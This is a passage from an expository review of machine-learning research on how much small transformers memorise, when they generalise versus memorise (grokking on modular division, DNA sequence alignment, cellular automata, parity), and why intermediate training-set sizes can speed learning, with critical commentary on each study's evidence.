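The rate of about two bits per parameter matches an older estimate. According to Basareh and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li measured the same rate in language models trained on invented biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, they measured about one bit per parameter, so the rate depends on training as well as model size.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without a model, each token takes 11 bits to record. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half, recording it takes one bit, which saves ten. The total saving across the dataset is the amount the model has memorised. As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, this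 amount rose and then levelled off, and they took the maximum as the model's capacity.

Models with one to eight layers and d from 32 to 256 stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only about 9%.

These parameter counts include the embedding table, so the table can't explain the gap between 3.6 and 2. Part of the gap probably comes from the different measures. Morris and colleagues give credit for partial knowledge, such as narrowing an answer to two tokens. Basareh and colleagues count a dataset only if the model gets every fact right, and give no credit for any certainty beyond what that requires.

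With real facts, training can fail well before a model reaches its capacity. In *Capacity Matters*, Changalidis and Härmä (2025) trained small transformers on triples from a database of medical terms. Models with larger embeddings learned faster, but all models with embedding sizes between 8 and 128 ended up storing about 46,900 of 50,000 triples. With 100,000 triples, most stored about 88,200, and a two-layer model with an embedding size of 8 stored 85,900. Extra layers slowed learning and didn't increase the number of triples finally stored. In their summary, they describe embedding size as the main influence on both learning speed and capacity, but their measurements support only the claim about speed.

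Even Changalidis and Härmä's smallest models had 2.9 million parameters. At two bits per parameter, they could store 5.8 million bits, while 100,000 triples need less than 2 million. The models must have missed the remaining triples for a reason other than lack of space, and their paper does not establish the cause.

### A race between memorising and generalising

Unlike random facts, data that follows a rule can be learned without memorising every example. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that performance on new text began to improve once the training data exceeded the model's capacity. They suggest that a full model has to share information between examples and so learns general patterns. If this were the whole explanation, a model with enough capacity would memorise the examples first.

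Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested this idea with modular division. Dividing a by b means finding the number whose product with b leaves a remainder of a when divided by the modulus. Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They used prime moduli, for which every division except by zero has exactly one answer.

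Their transformers had two layers, one attention head and an embedding length d from 10 to 1,000. With a modulus of 113, the models had from about 5,500 to 32 million parameters. They trained each size with ten different seeds on half of all possible divisions, for up to 5,000 epochs. Since the feed-forward width p was always 4d, the experiments can't separate the effect of a longer embedding from that of a wider feed-forward layer.

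They first measured capacity on random labels, as Morris and colleagues did, and found 0.785 bits per parameter. This is far below 3.6, perhaps because they trained with strong weight decay and dropout, which both discourage memorising. For the race, a rate measured under the same training conditions is more relevant than the most a transformer could store. However, the estimate comes from models with d between 10 and 22, and they applied it to much larger ones.

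With a modulus of 113, the training half contains 6,328 divisions. Song and Ye count 6.85 bits for each answer, or about 43,300 bits in total. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a model needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise them all, which corresponds to d = 38.

They then measured a memorising time and a generalising time for each model size. The memorising time is the number of epochs until the model reaches 99% training accuracy on an equally large dataset with random labels. The generalising time is the number of epochs until it reaches 99% test accuracy on division.

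The memorising time depended mainly on how full the model would be. If f is the dataset's share of the model's capacity, their fit is:

```
memorising time  ≈  12.068 × exp(11.109 × f)   epochs
```

For a modulus of 113, this gives:

| Share of capacity (f) | Model size | d | Epochs to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110,000 | 55 | 3,100 |
| 0.3 | 184,000 | 72 | 340 |
| 0.2 | 276,000 | 89 | 110 |
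| 0.1 | 552,000 | 128 | 37 |

A model that is half full therefore takes about 84 times as long to memorise its data as one that is a tenth full. This may be an underestimate, because the fit leaves out the roughly one quarter of runs that didn't finish within 5,000 epochs.

Larger models also generalise faster, but the gain is smaller. According to a second fit, making the model five times as large cuts the generalising time by a factor of about six. This difference explains the main result:

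- The smallest models learn neither the training set nor the rule in the time allowed.
- Mid-sized models generalise without a delay, including many that have room to memorise the whole training set, because memorising would take them longer.
- Larger models memorise first and generalise afterwards, because memorising has become the faster of the two.

A model with enough capacity to store the training set therefore does not always memorise first. With a modulus of 113, every seed showed a delay at d = 62 (about 138,000 parameters), which is 2.5 times the size needed to store the training set.

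Song and Ye use "grokking" for much shorter delays than those in the modular addition experiments. They count any positive delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 98% test accuracy, and at d = 62 the shortest was two epochs. They also classify each model size by its fastest seed, so a size counts as generalising without delay even if only one of ten runs did.

Training accuracy was measured with dropout on, and test accuracy with dropout off. On random labels, switching dropout off and scoring after each epoch cut memorising times by a factor of 2 to 14. Some mid-sized models may therefore have stored the training answers earlier than the scores suggest.

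### Predicting where the delay begins

If the race explains the delay, the delay should begin at the model size where the two times are equal. For ten moduli between 97 and 139, Song and Ye found a rank correlation of 0.988 between the predicted and actual sizes. But the delay typically began at a size about 32% below the prediction, and for modular addition at around 59% below.

One possible reason is that random labels are a poor substitute for real ones. A model that has learned part of the rule has less to memorise, so it may reach perfect training accuracy sooner on division than on random labels. Song and Ye's random dataset also had random input tokens, while every real input is written as a division.

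For division, the race predicted the starting point better than capacity alone did. In a comparison that pooled modular addition with a single usable result for division, the race gave no detectable improvement over capacity, but there were only six cases.

Song and Ye also extended their formulas to larger moduli. The number of training examples grows roughly with the square of the modulus, which makes memorising slower at any given model size. The formulas predict that above a modulus of about 168, memorising is never consistently faster than generalising, however large the model.

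The prediction held only roughly. At moduli of 173, 181 and 191, five model sizes still showed a delay in all ten seeds. At 197 and 199, none of the 19 sizes tested at each modulus did, although the largest had about 10 million parameters. Some individual runs did show a delay, including 30 of 190 at 199 and eight of ten for one model size at 197. In a separate experiment at 197 with only five seeds, a 3.3-million-parameter model showed a delay in every run. So at these moduli, whether a model "consistently" memorises first depends partly on the number of seeds.

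Changing the amount of data gave a clearer result. At a modulus of 197, Song and Ye reduced the training share from 50% to 40%, 30% and 25%. With five seeds, consistent delays began at about 760,000 parameters for the 40% share, 210,000 for 30% and 110,000 for 25%. Less data makes memorising faster, so smaller models can memorise before they generalise. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' earlier finding that models trained on a large share of the pairs, or with a modulus of 401, generalised without a delay.

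### Storing errors alongside the rule

A network can keep both solutions, whichever appears first. Keeping both helps it fit a training set that includes random wrong answers, because it can only memorise those answers. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on such data in *To Grok or Not to Grok*.

The main network in one study had no attention, just one hidden layer of 500 neurons that squared their inputs. The researchers trained it on half of the addition table for a modulus of 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers, about 1,650 of them, with random ones. Without weight decay, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training set, including the random answers, and nearly 100% on unseen pairs with correct answers. So near-perfect accuracy on new inputs doesn't rule out that a network has memorised many training examples.

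The two solutions were in largely separate neurons. Neurons that follow the rule have periodic weights, like the addition circuit in transformers, so Doshi and colleagues gave each neuron a score for how periodic its weights were. The scores fell into two groups, and they then removed neurons one at a time:

| Neurons removed first | Accuracy on the wrong training answers | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
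|---|---|---|
| Least periodic | Falls | Stays high |
| Most periodic | Stays high | Falls |

The counting experiments lacked this kind of intervention, which shows that the network's answers depend on both groups.

At its highest useful strength, weight decay removed the stored errors. The network then gave the correct sum even for training pairs with wrong labels, so it scored about 65% on the training set and 100% on unseen pairs. The efficiency account of grokking would predict this, since every stored error requires extra weight norm. One-layer transformers with d = 128 responded similarly to weight decay, and their embeddings became more periodic. However, Doshi and colleagues did the removal experiments only on the network without attention.

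They also repeated the experiment with 5,000 hidden neurons. The network has no separate embedding dimension, so this changes only the width of the hidden layer. With squaring neurons, the wider network generalised slightly less well, which they attribute to its greater capacity to memorise. With ReLU neurons, the kind in the counting models, it did much better. At a width of 500, many ReLU networks had learned neither the rule nor all the training answers, and at 5,000 this failure largely disappeared. Extra neurons can therefore help a network memorise the answers or learn the rule, depending on which one the narrower network had too little room for.

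## Sequence alignment: when more examples slow learning

In modular addition, models with more training examples learned the rule sooner. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, the paper by So and colleagues that introduced the four random bits, shows a limit to this pattern. Its transformers learned to align short strings of DNA in the fewest training steps when the training set was of medium size. With larger sets, they still learned the task but took more steps.

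### Filling in a score matrix

Biologists align two strings of DNA to measure how similar they are. They write one string above the other and may leave gaps in either. The scoring scheme used by So and colleagues gives 5 for each pair of matching letters, −4 for each mismatch and −5 for each gap.

In 1970, Needleman and Wunsch published a method that finds the best total without trying every alignment. It fills in a matrix in which each entry is the best score for aligning the first few letters of one string with the first few letters of the other. Away from the border, each entry depends on three neighbours:

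```
entry = the largest of
    entry above and to the left, + 5 if the letters match or − 4 if not
    entry above, − 5
    entry to the left, − 5
```

For the strings ACG and AGT, this gives:

| | | A | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 0 | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| **A** | −5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| **C** | −10 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| **G** | −15 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

The border falls by 5 at each step because aligning a letter with nothing takes a gap. The two As match, so their entry is 0 + 5 = 5. For the last entry, G against T, the three options are 1 − 4 = −3, −4 − 5 = −9 and 5 − 5 = 0, so the best alignment scores 0. It uses two gaps:

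```
A   C   G   -
A   -   G   T
5  −5   5  −5   =  0
```

Writing the strings directly above each other gives one match and two mismatches, which is only −3.

In the main experiments each string had five letters, so the matrix had 36 entries. The model wrote them out row by row, so the three neighbours it needed for an entry were already in the text. It could in principle repeat the same small calculation 25 times.

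### The experiment

Each input is a pair of five-letter strings from a four-letter alphabet, so there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. The models that So and colleagues trained had three to six layers, and the deeper ones were also wider. The six-layer model had d = 384 and p = 1,536, which gives about 10.6 million parameters in its layers. The training sets came in ten sizes: 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 examples.

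They normally trained each combination with five random seeds, for at most 50,000 weight updates. Each update used 160 examples, so a full run made 40,000 passes over the smallest training set but 80 over the largest. An answer counted as right only if all 36 entries were right.

The six-layer model probably had room to memorise even the largest set. Ten letters contain 20 bits, so storing the matrix for one input takes at most 20 bits, and storing all 100,000 matrices takes at most 2 million. Other researchers measured a capacity of two bits per parameter for random facts. At that rate, the model could hold about ten times as much as the largest set requires.

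### The smallest size and the fastest size

So and colleagues separate two training set sizes. The critical dataset size is the smallest tested size at which at least one run reaches a chosen accuracy on new inputs within the budget. The optimal size is the one that reaches this accuracy in the fewest updates, on average. (Varma and colleagues defined the critical size differently, by comparing how efficient the memorised and general solutions are.)

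For the main threshold of 98%, the optimal size was between the critical size and 100,000. The paper plots both sizes without giving their values. Given the sizes tested, the optimal size must be between 500 and 50,000, and it shifted somewhat with the number of layers. The same pattern appeared with strings of four letters and with an eight-layer model.

Near the training-set size at which models began to get some new inputs right, adding examples could also reduce the number of updates needed to reach 98% accuracy on the training set. A model that only memorised would need more updates, because it would have more to store. The models had probably learned part of the rule, which gave them part of the training answers without memorising them.

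### Four random bits

The four random bits at the end of each target test this explanation. A model can get them right only by memorising them, but it can get the matrix right by memorising it or by using the rule.

With small training sets, accuracy on the matrices and on the bits rose at similar speeds and accuracy on new matrices stayed near zero, as expected if the models were memorising examples. With larger sets, the models learned the training matrices before the bits, even though a matrix has 36 entries. *A Data-Scaling Sweet Spot in Structured Algorithmic Learning*, a related presentation at ICML 2026, adds that the gap between learning the matrices and learning the bits widened in the conditions where accuracy on new inputs improved.

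When accuracy on new matrices began to rise, accuracy on the training matrices was roughly the sum of accuracy on new matrices and accuracy on the bits. The sum probably works only early on because it counts examples twice if the model has both memorised them and learned a rule that solves them. Suppose a model has memorised 20% of the training examples, and its partial rule solves 10% of all inputs, independently of which ones it has memorised. It then gets 28% of the training matrices right, close to the sum of 30%. If both shares were 60%, it would get 84% right, while the sum would be 120%.

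Accuracy on the bits is still only a reference point, and the test doesn't show which mechanism the weights implement. Apparent memorisation might include copying from nearby entries, for example.

### Why more data might slow learning

In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, So and colleagues attributed the slowdown to the length of the output. They argued that once a model has learned most of the rule, each additional example adds another full matrix with errors that the model has to correct one by one.

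This explanation accounts for slow progress on the training set better than it accounts for slow progress on new inputs, since corrections memorised for one matrix don't help with another. A further experiment also weakens it, because models that had to write only nine entries of the matrix still learned fastest with a training set of intermediate size, although there was only one run per size.

The revised version, from November 2026, proposes a different cause: small samples contain accidental statistical hints that help a model find the rule, and larger samples dilute them. The evidence comes from elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, and a rule lists the new value for each:

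| Pattern | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 150 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule's number is its row of the table read as a binary number. Rule 90 gives 1 when the two neighbours differ, and rule 150 gives 1 when an odd number of the three cells are 1.

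The rules differ in how much a model can learn from only some of the cells. If all patterns are equally common, the best possible guess is right this often:

| Cells the guess can use | Rule 110 | Rule 90 | Rule 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |
| The best one | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |
| The best two | 87.5% | 100% | 50% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model can learn rule 110 gradually, first by answering 1 more often than 0, then by using two of the cells, then all three. Under rule 90, it can do no better than guessing until it uses both neighbours together, and under rule 150, until it uses all three cells.

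So and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to write out the next eight rows from a starting row of 20 cells. All three rules had the same starting rows, output length and training settings, with nine runs for each size (three samples of the data, each with three sets of starting weights). The models still learned the rules differently, so output length alone can't explain the results. So and colleagues identify partial hints like those in the table as a key factor.

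### Accidental hints

For rule 90, such hints arise only by chance. A cell's new value equals its left neighbour when its right neighbour is 0, which is true of exactly half of all possible rows. At any one position, the share typically differs from half by about 1.6 percentage points in a random sample of 1,000 rows, and by about 0.16 points in a sample of 100,000.

A hint of this kind can direct the model to a cell that matters, even though the hint doesn't hold in general. Once the model uses one neighbour, using the other also starts to help. With a very large sample, neither neighbour is useful alone, so the model has little to learn from at the start of training.

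To add stronger hints, So and colleagues trained models on rows with 13 to 15 ones among the 20 cells. With 14 ones, always answering 0 is right for 56% of cells at the first step, and using one neighbour raises this to 70%. Models trained on such rows learned rule 90 faster, even though the test used ordinary random rows, which lack these hints. The models must therefore have learned something more general. However, restricting the number of ones also changes other properties of the data, and the experiment can't isolate which property helps.

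In a more careful design that removed hints, So and colleagues built two kinds of training set with identical next rows. Under rule 90, exactly four starting rows lead to the same next row, because flipping every second cell, or all cells, doesn't change which neighbours differ. One kind of training set used two of the four starting rows, chosen at random. The other always paired a row with its opposite, the same row with 0s and 1s swapped. It also included each next row's opposite equally often, so no single cell predicted anything at the first step.

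This comparison is closer than the one with extra 1s, but the pairing also changes how similar the starting rows are, and it removes hints only from the first of the eight steps. The comparison also measures how fast the models learned the training set, which is less direct evidence of how they perform on new inputs. According to So and colleagues, the automata experiments together support their explanation.

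### A rival explanation

Accidental patterns may speed up learning even if they contain no information about the rule. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies parity tasks in which only some of the input bits affect the output. Rules 90 and 150 are such tasks, with two and three relevant bits respectively.

In one experiment, the correct answer depended on 6 of 20 input bits. A small network without attention needed about 1,500 steps to learn the task with 16,384 examples and more than 2,000 with all 1,048,576 possible examples. Every step used the whole training set, so training on the smaller set also took roughly 100 times less computation.

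Liu and colleagues then adjusted the small training set so that no bit was 1 more often than 0, either overall or for either answer. The network learned just as fast as before. Training first on a small set with random labels and then on the full data with correct labels also sped up learning, although random labels contain no information about the rule. Transformers also learned modular addition faster when they were first trained on random labels.

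They attribute the effect to accidental patterns that make the weights in some layers grow faster than in others. In a two-layer network, the signal that trains the first layer is proportional to the weights of the second, which start out small. A small sample contains stronger accidental patterns than a large one, and fitting them increases the second layer's weights, so the first layer learns faster.

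If this is right, choosing better starting weights should remove the advantage of small samples. It did in the parity experiments, where the network without attention learned as well from the full data as from the small set when each layer had suitable starting weights. In transformers, multiplying the starting query and key matrices by eight greatly helped training on large datasets and helped much less on small ones.

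Both explanations start from accidental patterns that fade as the sample grows, and both could be partly true. The random-label results are strong evidence that hints about the rule aren't necessary for a speed-up. But neither group tested the layer explanation on alignment. In additional checks, So and colleagues varied depth, batch size and weight decay, but not the starting scale of individual layers.

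### Which tasks slow down

Three-digit multiplication didn't show the slowdown. When So and colleagues trained models on 500 to 500,000 pairs of numbers, larger sets sped up learning over much of this range. This at least shows that their way of measuring speed doesn't produce a slowdown by itself. Ten-digit addition had no optimal intermediate training-set size either.

But when models multiplied four-digit numbers and wrote out the partial products before the final sum, learning slowed with more data. The difference between alignment and multiplication therefore depends partly on what the model has to write. The two multiplication tasks also use numbers of different sizes, so writing out the steps may not be the only cause. In a fourth task, filling in a table of the fewest edits that turn one string into another, an intermediate amount of data worked best, as in alignment.

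Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, had found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Their transformers, with 35 million parameters, multiplied two numbers of up to a million and gave the remainder after dividing by 67. Every model trained on 600 million examples in total, but the number of different examples varied:

| Different examples | Average accuracy | Runs with at least 99% accuracy |
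|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| New examples throughout | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

Models trained on the smaller sets failed because they overfitted, and those trained on the larger sets failed because they hadn't learned the task in time. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 models trained on 100 million different examples reached 99%, but none of the models that saw only new examples did. Medium-sized sets also gave the best results for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and they let four-layer models learn some matrix calculations that had previously required eight layers.

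### What counts as slow

With more training examples, learning alignment took more updates and so more computation. Each update uses 160 examples, so one pass over the training set takes about 31 updates with 5,000 examples and 625 with 100,000. Learning took fewer passes as the set grew. The results do not show that larger training sets lower final accuracy.

The averages also leave out every run that didn't reach the threshold within 50,000 updates. If only one of five runs succeeds at one size, after 10,000 updates, while all five succeed at another after 15,000, the first size looks faster even though most of its runs failed. This could make an intermediate size look faster than a larger one. If the excluded runs were mostly at the largest sizes, however, the true slowdown would be greater than it appears in the graphs. Without weight decay, few runs reached the high thresholds, especially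 at small sizes, so the evidence there is weaker.

The threshold is somewhat noisy. Accuracy is recorded in steps of 1/80, so reaching 98% requires at least 79 correct answers out of 80. A run counts from the first time it reaches this score, even if its accuracy falls again. A model that solves 95% of all inputs would pass about 9% of random tests of this size. Small differences between neighbouring training-set sizes therefore mean little, and the exact position of the optimum is much less certain than the slowdown.
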